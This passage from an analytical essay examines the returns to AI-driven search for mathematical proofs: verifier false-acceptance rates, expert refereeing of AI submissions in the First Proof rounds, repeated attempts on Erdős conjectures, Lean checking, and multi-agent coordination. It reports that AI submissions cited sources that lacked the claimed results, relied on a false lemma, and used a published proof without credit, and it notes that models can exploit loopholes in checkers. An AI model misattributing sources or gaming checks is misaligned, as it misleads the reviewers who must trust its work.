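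where θ measures how well researchers can search a complex space. As θ approaches zero, this expression approaches ln Z, and discoveries grow only in proportion to the number of ideas the researcher can draw on. Better AI raises θ. If θ stayed above zero permanently, even slightly, growth would eventually accelerate without limit.

However, Agrawal and colleagues assume, but do not derive, that θ falls back towards zero as knowledge grows, because the number of combinations eventually overwhelms any method of search. An advance in AI then speeds up discovery for a while but leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged, much as one new model lowered costs in the pool for a time. In their model, AI that helps researchers find existing knowledge raises the long-run rate as well.

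*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, a later paper by the same economists, models a search in which AI ranks costly tests so that researchers can run the most promising first. In the pool, a ranking that let the searcher in round eleven skip the 600 problems that are still hopeless would reduce the cost of a solution from $23,000 to about $8,200.

### Can improvement stay ahead?

Renewal requires models to improve faster than search uses up the problems they can solve. OpenAI's August results are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the company published no comparison with an older model. Within a day, Levent Alpöge solved five of the ten problems using Fable, a model Anthropic had already released, with a generic prompt and no internet access. The mathematician Elliot Glazer suspected that OpenAI's new model was not a step change and that the results owed much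 to a concerted effort to find them.

Better models probably did account for some of the results. A month before the release, Yuen tried GPT-5.5 on his own problem about repeated quantum games, and it made little progress. OpenAI's new model solved it, and Fable seems to have as well. But Alpöge's five solutions suggest that much of the apparent new supply was a backlog of problems that nobody had tried with the models already available, which Mowshowitz calls an overhang. Searchers can use up a backlog just as they use up easy problems, and only better models or methods will replace it. Comparing the success rates of successive models on the same list of problems would help to separate the effect of better models from that of the backlog.

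Nobody can predict which problems a new model will make solvable. Mowshowitz noted that the ten August problems were precisely stated, had plenty of surrounding theory and had received relatively little attention for their importance. But he wrote this description afterwards, and it surely fits many problems that remain unsolved. Even optimists have misjudged the pace. In March 2025 Tamay Besiroglu bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that within five years AI would be able to write number theory papers good enough for a top journal, for at most $100,000 each. Besiroglu's median estimate was just after 2030. Litt conceded in August 2026, although no such paper had yet appeared.

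Those who expect a hard core to remain can accept all of this, but they reply that each new model brings only the most accessible of the remaining problems within reach, so the rest are harder on average and the next model has to be better still. In the pool, 600 problems are still hopeless after the new model arrives. Methods also run out of problems they can solve. The techniques behind the unit distance disproof produced several results within weeks, but *Discrepancy of geometric incidences* already needed a new argument, because the bound that Goh and Hatami had relied on does not work in higher dimensions.

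The best-known problems in this supposed core keep getting solved, which weakens the reply. It is safe to predict that some problems will remain, but the prediction is little help in judging returns unless someone names the problems beforehand. One candidate is the sum-product conjecture for whole numbers, the version that interested Erdős most. The counterexamples over the real numbers need fields whose degree grows with the size of the set. Whole numbers belong to a field of degree one, so the same method does not apply to them.

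## The view that checking and understanding set the limit

Every figure for the pool of 1,000 problems assumed that the searcher recognises a correct proof immediately and without effort. Some mathematicians think that recognising correct proofs now takes the most effort. AI systems can produce candidate proofs for a few dollars each, but someone then has to work out which are correct, what they prove and why they matter. If that work falls to a few experts, the returns to search can fall even if plenty of solvable problems remain.

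### How errors fill the accepted pile

Suppose an attempt has probability p of producing a correct answer, and the verifier accepts every correct answer it receives. It also accepts a wrong answer with probability f, the false-acceptance rate. Out of all attempts, a share p are correct and pass, and a share f(1 − p) are wrong and pass anyway. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

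p / (p + f(1 − p)).

| Chance p that an attempt is correct | Accepted answers that are correct, f = 1% | Accepted answers that are correct, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% |

Suppose each attempt has a small probability p of being correct, and the verifier accepts correct answers along with a fraction f of wrong ones. The accepted answers then include about f/p wrong ones for each correct one. If a problem is ten times harder, so that p falls to a tenth of its value, f must also fall to a tenth to keep that ratio the same.

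The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. A thousand times as many attempts produce a thousand times as many correct answers, and a thousand times as many wrong ones that pass. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out what this means for a searcher who makes N attempts at one problem and hands in a random answer from those that passed. Let s = p + f(1 − p) be the chance that a single attempt passes. The chance of handing in a correct answer is

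(p/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, because some candidate will eventually pass, but the first factor does not change. With p = 0.1% and f = 1%, a searcher with unlimited attempts still submits a wrong answer 91% of the time. This error rate is higher if the verifier also rejects some correct answers.

As the model solves the problems it can, wrong proofs make up a growing share of those that pass the verifier. In the first round on the pool of 1,000 problems, the model writes 11.5 correct proofs and about 988 wrong ones, and a verifier with f = 1% passes ten of the wrong ones. Referees who read everything that passes have to read 1.9 proofs for each correct one in the first round, 4.5 in the tenth and about 11 in the fiftieth. The 800 hopeless problems alone add eight false proofs to the referees' reading each round.

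Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan described this ceiling in 2024 for computer code checked by unit tests. According to Iyengar, they also found that the best number of attempts is often small. Using a better model to raise p may not solve the problem, because f can rise too. Iyengar reports that on three sets of programming tasks, f rose with the ability of the model that wrote the code, presumably because better models make more plausible mistakes. A stricter pass mark may correct for this when the verifier gives a score, but a verifier that only reports pass or fail has no pass mark to adjust.

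### Imperfect verifiers in practice

The gap between producing a correct answer and picking it out can be very large. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 98% of competition problems, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43% of them.

A second check helps less in practice than it would if verifiers' mistakes were independent, because verifiers often make the same mistakes. If two verifiers each accept 1% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, both accept only 0.01%, and the share of accepted answers that are correct at p = 0.1% rises from 9% to 91%. But when Iyengar tested eight language models as judges on a set of competition problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. A majority vote will accept those answers however many judges take part. Extra votes lower the share of correct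 answers if they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. This happened on the competition problems, though not on a set of difficult science questions.

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, got better results from unreliable verifiers by weighting them unequally. Their system, Weaver, estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others, using known answers for only about 1% of the questions. The idea is that accurate verifiers often agree because they tend to be right about the same answers, while one that guesses agrees with the others no more often than chance. With a mid-sized open model writing the answers, Weaver picked a correct one 87.7% of the time on average, compared with 86.7% for OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini.

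The estimate assumes that verifiers make their mistakes independently, which the eight judges did not. Checking also took a lot of computing. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that beating a simple majority vote can take 10 to 128 times as much computing per question. They then trained a small model to imitate the whole panel. It kept 98.7% of the panel's accuracy and cut the computing for checks by up to 99.97%. Automatic checking can therefore take very little computing, at least for questions that resemble those with known answers.

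Iyengar developed a method for dividing a budget between more attempts, other models and more checks. Across seven sets of tasks, it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible division, while every fixed rule in the comparison fell at least 2.5 points short on at least one set. But the method needs a trial run in which somebody has marked each answer right or wrong, typically 8 to 64 answers per task. For open problems in research mathematics, those marks would have to come from experts, whose time the method is supposed to save.

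More attempts can also do harm. Many systems keep whichever answer gets the highest score from a verifier, and Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show how this can go wrong. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers follow two bell curves, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one after about

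n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

attempts. With means one point apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.4, that takes only 23 attempts. From then on the searcher is mostly selecting flukes, and accuracy eventually falls towards zero.

Even finding out whether selection helps takes many answers. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) considered 100 questions with up to 64 answers each, and asked how accurate the top-scored answer is for every number of answers from 1 to 64. Generating 6,400 answers gives a fair estimate of each of the 64 accuracies, but somebody who then picks the number of answers that looks best will tend to pick one whose accuracy was overestimated by chance. Guaranteeing all 64 estimates to within about three percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 192,000 answers by a standard method. Sarkar and Baichoo's method needed 79,133,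 mainly because it returns to the same questions in every round, so differences between questions do not increase the number of answers required.

The false-acceptance problem appeared on real proofs at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest with six problems worth seven points each. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that took part officially. A panel of models approved its proofs for all six problems, but the official graders gave only four full marks. The proofs for problems 3 and 6 received one point each. The total was enough for a gold medal. Those two problems are traditionally the hardest, where the formula predicts errors will be concentrated. A separate jury of models had also credited both proofs.

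AI checkers are improving quickly, though. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested how many errors AI checkers catch in economics papers that evaluate public policies. The best checker caught about 30% at the start of 2025 and 99% in July 2026, and the lowest cost of catching half of the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in a year. If each wrong paper contains a single error, catching 99% corresponds to f = 1%. That is good enough when one attempt in ten succeeds, but when one in a thousand succeeds, it still leaves about ten wrong answers for each correct one. Gaps in a research proof may also be harder to spot than mistakes in an economics paper.

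### Better tests against more candidates

Drug companies have faced a similar choice for decades. The cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though laboratories became able to screen compounds far faster. In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley argued that this happened because the screening tests had become worse at predicting what works in patients. In their model, raising the correlation between a test's result and the clinical outcome by 0.1 can help as much as screening ten or even a hundred times as many compounds.

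Suppose a laboratory screens N compounds and develops the one with the best test score. If the score has correlation ρ with clinical quality and both follow bell curves, the expected quality of the chosen compound is ρ times the expected maximum of N random draws. That maximum is about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean for 1,000 compounds and 3.85 for 10,000. With ρ = 0.5, screening 10,000 compounds instead of 1,000 raises the expected quality from 1.62 to 1.93. Raising ρ to 0.6 while still screening 1,000 compounds has about the same effect, giving 1.94.

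The maximum grows very slowly with N, whereas ρ multiplies the whole maximum. The same should hold for any search that ranks candidates by an imperfect score, including a proof search in which a language model ranks the candidates.

### First Proof

Mathematicians usually check a proof by having specialists read it carefully, and the First Proof project has shown how hard that can be. In its first round, in February 2026, the organisers released ten problems from their own unpublished work and gave anyone a week to try them, with no formal grading. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers soon found that some of the solutions were "nearly impossible to vet for correctness".

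OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten First Proof problems. It reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that, after feedback from experts, it thought at least five of the proofs had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI employs mathematicians and had good reason to be careful, but it also believed a false proof of the second problem until the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians changed its mind.

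For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited thirty referees. The referees classed submissions as essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. In borderline cases between minor and major revisions, the organisers asked whether they would trust a competent mathematician to make the repair without checking it again. Seven of the ten problems had at least one submission in the top two classes, and two more had a submission that substantial human work might repair.

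The referees' complaints help explain why the reading took so long. The AI systems tended to write out routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments" or to a paper that did not contain the result. One submission on the third problem, about weighted sums of random variables, relied on a false lemma, which the referees had to disprove by constructing a counterexample. A second lemma supposedly came from the literature, but it does not seem to appear in the works the submission cites. On the second problem, three systems adapted a published proof by the person who had set the problem, and two of them did not cite it, which only a reader who knew that paper would have noticed.

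The 39 submissions cost about $9,100 in computing, of which the ten from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117. Thirty referees met for two days to grade them, using about 60 days of expert time, or a day and a half per submission. A third round followed in October, again with thirty reviewers who met for two days. *Frontier AI Systems Solve up to 9/10 Problems in First Proof Benchmark* (First Proof, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems in that round for a total of $36. The cost of an answer had fallen by more than two thirds in four months, but reading one still took about as long.

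The 372 results that OpenAI released that month would take about 570 days of expert time at the same pace. A profession with tens of thousands of members could handle that much reading, but it is short of people qualified to judge any particular paper. Abouzaid and colleagues needed several rounds of invitations to find three referees for each problem, even with suggestions from the people who had set the problems. In September, before the release, OpenAI had set up an outside group to advise it on the review and communication of such results, as described in its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

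The organisers of the third round also tried to shift some of the burden onto the AI systems. An incorrect solution could now receive a negative score, while a blank scored zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, points out that this scoring counts the work of reading a wrong proof as part of the result. If a correct answer earned one point and a wrong one lost one, a system should submit only when its answer is more likely right than wrong. By the formula, an accepted answer meets that standard when p > f(1 − p), or roughly when p > f. Anthropic's entry left some problems blank, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

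These rounds also provide evidence against the view that checking is the limit. The best system in October, which academics built on several commercial models, solved nine of the ten problems. When most submissions are correct, referees waste little time on false ones. But mathematicians had already solved these problems in at most twelve pages, so p was far higher than it is for a typical open problem. Writing had improved less than correctness, and a third of the best system's answers received negative average scores for exposition.

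Even expert grades are not a fixed standard. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), leaving out a nontrivial argument is a serious fault under the grading rules for olympiad solutions, but a minor one under the rules for expert-level proofs if the author states the missing claim and gives a plausible route to it. Accepting the same proof can therefore be an error under one set of rules and correct under the other. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the second-round reports to test automatic checkers and kept only the submissions on which the referees had agreed.

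### What Lean settles

The natural reply is to have Lean check the proofs. The chance that Lean accepts a false proof of the statement it is given is close to zero. If f = 0, every accepted proof is correct however small p is, so a searcher can make a million attempts without sending a referee a false proof.

Checking takes some care, because a model that tries many approaches may find a loophole instead of a proof. For their benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom used a checker that rejects any submission that redefines a term in the question or assumes an extra axiom. It also replays the whole proof, in case the submission switched off part of the checking.

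Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what the mathematician meant. Adamczewski and Bloom give the example of Erdős Problem 741, part of which depends on the "density" of a set of numbers. Google DeepMind's system disproved the statement under one definition of density and proved it under another, and the question is still open under a third. Both proofs were valid, but someone still had to decide which of them, if either, answered Erdős's question.

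Large-scale search makes such mismatches more likely to surface. Suppose 20 of 1,000 formal statements contain a slip that makes them easy to prove. If the model proves half of those 20 and 1% of the other 980, it will return ten proofs of faulty statements and about ten of sound ones. About half of the accepted proofs will then be for the wrong problem, even though Lean checked them all correctly. A person has to compare each statement with the original only once, however many attempts follow. Bloom did this himself for the 18 conjectures in the benchmark that a program had translated into Lean.

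Nobody had yet done this for OpenAI's October release when Leech and colleagues wrote about the release four days later. About 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof. The other 216 or so depended on human readers or AI checkers, and OpenAI had already withdrawn three papers.

Many results have no Lean proof because Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, has gaps. Sometimes it lacks even the definitions needed to state the question. A nearly perfect verifier therefore helps most in fields that volunteers have already covered, such as number theory and combinatorics, and less in fields whose basic objects Mathlib doesn't yet define.

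A proof can also pass a computer check without anyone understanding it. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Levent Alpöge's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a broader form of the Riemann hypothesis, takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean. Someone reading a line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to read it. Lean establishes that the theorem is true, but it doesn't pick out the ideas that made the proof work and that might work elsewhere.

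### Understanding and the choice of questions

How much that matters depends on what a solution is for. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, expected no direct practical use for any of the October results. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he argued that their value would come later, if and when mathematicians understood the new ideas in the 372 papers and could use them for other things. He thought this was a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people were happy to leave the understanding and applications to AI as well.

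The argument is weakest at this exception. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had already adapted the unit distance proof for Saha and colleagues, although they chose the question and pointed the model to the proof. If AI systems can do more of this, a result that no person understands may still lead to others, and slow human reading would limit what people learn from mathematics more than how fast it advances.

David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, does not think checking and understanding can be separated. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) begins with a line from the geometer William Thurston, who held that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems alone. Bessis's own best theorem is a remark at the bottom of the last slide of a talk. He hoped a younger mathematician would work out the details, but his claim to the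 result removed the incentive for anyone to write it up. Hundreds of AI results could have the same effect on a larger scale. Once a problem counts as solved, a mathematician gets little credit for a readable proof, even if the field needs one.

Bessis also describes one of his theorems that takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right. Others have argued more generally that finding the right definition or question can be harder than answering the question. The project's original paper, *First Proof* (2026), limits its test to the "final and most well-specified stage" of research, when mathematicians already understand the question. In their report on the second round, Abouzaid and colleagues write that discovering good conjectures and concepts is at least as important as proving things about them.

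One of their own problems illustrates this view. Sucharit Sarkar, of the University of California, Los Angeles, contributed a question about a new way of building a geometric space from a string of symbols. Sarkar considered the definition itself to be what was new. He and his co-authors proved one basic property of the space in about an hour, spent two or three more hours trying to prove a stronger one, and then quickly found a counterexample. An AI system that answered the question would have saved them an afternoon.

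The computer scientist Mark Braverman wants mathematicians to ask what they want to happen to their field as AI develops. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), he thinks they become spectators when they ask only what will happen, which is what most discussion focuses on. On this view, choosing problems well matters more when proofs are easy to produce, since a searcher can now get answers to thousands of questions that nobody needed to ask. It is harder to say whether people will remain better than AI at choosing problems. Abouzaid and colleagues had no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure how well AI systems come up with interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

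## Do more attempts at the same problem keep paying?

The simplest test of diminishing returns is to run the same model on the same problem more times. Researchers have rarely done this on open problems and published the failures as well as the successes. The main exception is FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark that Epoch AI released in September 2026, for which Adamczewski and Bloom ran one model on the same conjectures up to six times.

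### The benchmark run

Bloom chose the benchmark's 68 conjectures from the 652 problems on his website that were still open. He looked for the most interesting and difficult ones, and each had to be important enough that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. To solve one, a model has to write a Lean proof of the conjecture or its negation. Each model made one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

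Of the five models, only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any of the conjectures, and it solved two (3%). The other four were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Problem 74 concerns networks that are very nearly two-colourable in every finite part. Erdős and his co-authors suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours to give neighbouring points different colours, and Astra disproved this for $218. It also proved, for $247, that the pairwise sums of any n whole numbers have many different prime factors between them (problem 126).

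Astra's actual budget was larger than $300. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the software that tracked spending used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Failed attempts actually cost $545–572. With the extra money, Astra also disproved problem 1, for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left this out of the score because the cost exceeded the limit. The failures still count, since an attempt that fails with $550 would also have failed with $300. However, the model's budget display showed about $140 left when it had already spent $300, and a model with the correct figure might have paced itself differently.

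### Some 130 further attempts

Adamczewski and Bloom kept running Astra on the same conjectures, using larger budgets and different agent settings. The table combines these attempts with the benchmark run.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Problem 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Problem 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
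| Problem 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Problem 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | None | 0 of 172 | – |

The other seven conjectures had only one completed attempt each. Epoch AI stresses that the table is not a benchmark score, because budgets, settings and the number of attempts varied.

The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 and produced two official solutions, an average of $10,000 each. Reaching five solutions took over $220,000. The extra $200,000 added three solutions, at about $67,000 each. But Astra had already disproved problem 1, one of those three, in the benchmark run. Only the solutions to problems 548 and 571 were new, which makes the cost $100,000 per new solution.

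The $20,000 seems to count only the first $300 of each benchmark attempt. The 65 failures cost about $550 each, or around $36,000 in total. If the $220,000 includes all of that, the further attempts cost about $183,000, or a little over $90,000 for each new solution. Some of this money went on conjectures that Astra had already solved, but this barely affects the estimate because the eight repeat solutions of problems 74 and 126 cost only about $1,300 in total.

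The further attempts cost about $1,400 each on average, or somewhat less if the total includes attempts that technical faults cut short. The problems therefore got longer attempts as well as more of them, so it is hard to tell which helped. The proof of problem 548 cost $363, less than Astra had spent failing to solve it in the benchmark run, so a fresh start or a different setting must have helped. The proof of problem 571 cost $617, slightly above the benchmark's limit for a single attempt, and the second disproof of problem 1 cost $1,384, far above that limit.

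Astra solved 3 of 68 conjectures (4.4%) on the first attempt at each. In about 120 later attempts at the remaining conjectures, it solved two (1.7%), although each attempt cost more than twice as much. This drop is consistent with depletion, but the numbers are small. If the success rate had not changed, a drop this large would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

### What 172 failures rule out

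If the 172 attempts at the 56 unsolved conjectures were independent and all had the same chance p of success, the probability that all of them would fail is (1 − p)^172, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 1.7%. The success rate on these conjectures was therefore probably lower than that. At $1,400 an attempt, a 1.7% success rate means an expected cost (c/p) of about $80,000 per solution, and a lower rate means a higher cost.

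This limits only the average, and a few of the 56 could be much easier than the rest. Three attempts at a conjecture with p = 1/3 have a 30% chance of all failing, so one or two such conjectures could easily be among the failures. The chance that all three attempts fail on each of three such conjectures is less than 3%.

Problems 548 and 571 may be harder than their apparent p = 1/3 suggests. Suppose that these two and the 56 unsolved conjectures all had p = 1.1%. In 178 attempts, Astra should then have succeeded about twice, almost certainly on two different conjectures, and those two would seem easy afterwards. On this assumption, the pattern in the table has a probability of about 27%. If problems 548 and 571 have p = 1/3 and the other 56 have p = 0, the probability is about 20%. The results hardly favour either explanation, but the two explanations lead to very different forecasts. Another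 178 attempts at the 56 conjectures would solve about two more if they all have p = 1.1%, and none if they have p = 0.

### Why a failure lowers the odds for the next attempt

Runs of one model tend to fail on the same problems because they share its training. Similarly, a pollster usually learns less from five people in one household than from five people in different households.

*When More Sampling Hurts* applies the pollsters' standard correction to language models. If ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same problem, n attempts give as much information about the average success rate as

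n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.1, even a thousand attempts at one problem are worth fewer than ten independent ones.

Nobody has measured ρ for the Erdős conjectures. If it were 0.5, three attempts at the same conjecture would count as only 1.5 independent attempts. The 172 failures would then count as about 85, and the upper limit on the success rate would double from 1.7% to about 3.5%. The higher limit is better for predicting how Astra would do on other conjectures of this kind. The 1.7% limit still holds for the average success rate over these 56 conjectures, however much they differ in difficulty, provided that attempts at any one of them are independent.

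The correction applies to estimates of the success rate. Coverage can keep rising after the effective number of attempts has levelled off, but much more slowly than if every problem were equally hard. Suppose the success rates on a list average 3% and follow a beta distribution, a standard model for rates between 0 and 1, with ρ = 0.5. Ten attempts at each problem would then solve 8.5% of the list, and a hundred would solve 14.5%. If every problem had a 3% success rate, the figures would be 26% and 95%.

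In the same example, the next attempt at a problem has a success rate of 3%/(n + 1) after n failures, because each failure is evidence that the problem is one of the hard ones. The rate is 1.5% after one failure, 0.27% after ten and 0.03% after a hundred. At $300 an attempt, the price of the next attempt divided by its chance of success rises from $10,000 at the start to $110,000 after ten failures and about $1 million after a hundred.

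Astra's multiple solutions to the same problems give some idea of how much its attempts overlap. After what they call a superficial first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, the four proofs of problem 126 also used three, and the two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same. By their count, the twelve solutions contained about seven distinct arguments.

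Some repeated attempts were still useful. The weakest proof of problem 126 shows that the number of different primes grows at least as fast as n^(1/8), another improves this to n^(1/3), and the strongest to n^(1/2). Stopping at the first success might have produced a much weaker theorem.

### Predicting from a few attempts

Three attempts at each conjecture cannot show what thirty or three hundred would find. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that n attempts per problem determine coverage for up to n attempts and, except in special cases, no further. This holds even if the searcher has an unlimited supply of similar problems.

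The share of problems still unsolved after k attempts each is the average of (1 − p)^k across problems, where p is the chance that a single attempt solves a given problem. This share depends on the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^k. With n attempts per problem, a searcher can estimate only the first n of these averages.

A small version of their construction has two lists of problems. On the first, success rates range evenly from 0% to 100%. On the second, half the problems have a success rate of 21.1% and half have 78.9%. With three attempts at each problem, both lists give the same results: a quarter of the problems have no successes, a quarter have one, a quarter have two and a quarter have three. Even a million problems would not reveal the difference. A fourth attempt would barely separate the lists, leaving 20.0% of problems unsolved on the first and 19.4% on the second. After twenty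 attempts, 4.8% remain unsolved on the first and 0.4% on the second.

Singh and Singh also tested this on the logs of Brown and colleagues, who had drawn 10,000 answers per problem. They calculated which failure rates at 1,000 attempts were compatible with what a searcher would see after 16 attempts per problem. Depending on the model and the test, the highest compatible rate was from 1.5 to more than 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 attempts, the range on competition mathematics shrank to about 3%. Forecasters can narrow the range by assuming a curve, such as the power law, but their forecast then depends on an assumption about the hardest problems that they cannot check with a few attempts.

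Thirty attempts at each of the 56 unsolved conjectures could solve anywhere from none of them, if every attempt had no chance of success, to about 23, if every attempt had a 1.7% chance. At $1,400 each, those attempts would cost about $2.4 million. Epoch AI lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026, so some were certainly solvable, but other systems may have had a much better chance of solving them than Astra.

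### Continue or restart?

Instead of starting a new attempt, a searcher can extend one that has not finished. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, compare these options by dividing the work on a proof into finding a workable strategy and carrying it out. Let a block be a fixed amount of computing, and let α be the chance of finding a strategy in any block if the model has not already found one. Let ε(m) be the chance of completing the proof within m blocks, counting from the block in which the model finds the strategy. The chance of success within K blocks is then

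s(K) = α·ε(K) + α(1 − α)·ε(K − 1) + … + α(1 − α)^(K−1)·ε(1).

If one block is always enough to carry out a strategy, this reduces to 1 − (1 − α)^K, and one attempt of eight blocks is as likely to succeed as eight attempts of one block. If carrying out the strategy takes longer, splitting the budget wastes part of it. Suppose α is 2% and every proof needs two blocks. Eight one-block attempts would all fail, while at least one of four two-block attempts would succeed 7.8% of the time. A single eight-block attempt would succeed 13.2% of the time, because a strategy found in any of the first seven blocks leaves enough time to finish.

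Restarting works better than continuing the same attempt when a model either completes a strategy quickly or never does, because more time won't help once the model has failed to carry out its strategy.

Hasan and colleagues tested four models on 57 olympiad problems, using blocks of 200,000 tokens. To measure the second stage, completing the proof, separately, they gave the models a correct strategy in at most 25 words. GPT-5.5 completed the proof within one block in 162 of 171 trials and within eight blocks in 168. Claude Opus 4.8 completed it within one block in 113 trials and within eight in 153, so it gained much more from the extra tokens.

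They then compared policies by how many solutions each lost, relative to the better choice for each problem. Always restarting was better for GPT-5.5, and always continuing was better for Opus. The difference was largest for Muse Spark 1.2, which lost an average of 9.7 solutions at each decision point if it always continued and only 0.6 if it always restarted. A rule that used measurements of both stages lost 1.5 on average across the four models, only slightly better than the 1.8 lost by choosing the better fixed policy for each model in hindsight.

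On problem 74, letting Astra finish each attempt was cheaper than restarting would have been. Its six solutions cost $159 on average. Stopping each attempt at $84 and starting again would have succeeded a third of the time, at about $233 per solution. Six runs are not many, and finishing each attempt is easier to justify on a problem that the model always solves. But writing a proof in Lean adds to the second stage, which probably favours longer attempts on the other conjectures too.

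### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In all these comparisons, the attempts are independent of one another. OpenAI's September 2026 effort on the Navier–Stokes problem worked very differently. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the prize problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. It then set a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. OpenAI ran the model as many agents in parallel, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. It asked some groups to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth and others to prove that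 they can break down.

Other groups worked on easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out a flow. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler question after about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and included the Euler solution in their prompts. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used its Codex tool to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with other groups.

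About 88 hours after the effort began, a group with around 10,000 agents working at once found that a singularity can form. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. The agents had produced about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Willison prices the total at $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public rates. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result by far the most important proof an AI model had found until then, if it held up.

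Earlier attempts in this search affected later ones. OpenAI learned from an early success where to spend more, and the solution from that success gave later agents a better starting point. If the Euler proof raised p for every agent that received it, the formula for independent attempts with a fixed p no longer describes the search.

Dividing the work between proof and disproof is a simple form of coordination. *MELD* (2026) gives an example with two agents and two directions, only one of which is right. If the agents choose at random, both go the wrong way a quarter of the time, but a coordinator can prevent this by sending one in each direction. With N agents and N directions, agents choosing at random all miss the right direction with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37% when N is large.

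However, if thousands of agents each chose between two directions at random, both would almost certainly be tried. At that scale, assigning directions helps mainly if the model is biased, so that nearly all its agents would otherwise try to prove the same answer. Such a bias is quite likely when the agents share the same training.

Sharing ideas can make the overlap worse, because agents that read each other's work may all adopt the same mistake. *Barzilai-Borwein Fails Superlinear Convergence on an Open Set of Quadratics* (2026), a paper on an optimisation method, includes a prompt for up to 64 agents that guards against this. It tells the lead agent not to reveal the favoured approach to most of the others in the early rounds. The agents should combine ideas only after working on them separately for long enough to find the gaps. OpenAI seems to have followed a similar order, trying varied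 approaches first and sharing ideas later.

### The missing comparison

OpenAI reported no run in which the same model worked on Navier–Stokes without coordination, so it is unclear how much the coordination contributed. The Navier–Stokes run used 130 billion tokens across 10,000 agents, or 13 million each. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that a typical result in OpenAI's October release took 1 to 20 million tokens. The Navier–Stokes tokens would therefore have been enough for about 10,000 independent attempts of ordinary length.

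The result fits both a p of 0.03% for such an attempt and a p of zero. At 0.03%, ten thousand such attempts would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one solution. At zero, they would all have failed, and only coordination or much longer attempts could have worked.

Other factors make it even harder to tell how much coordination contributed. OpenAI switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through, and people decided when to move agents and which results to pass on. The rumour was also a hint that the problem was within reach, much as Huang had told the model in the prompt that a disproof of the sum-product conjecture existed.

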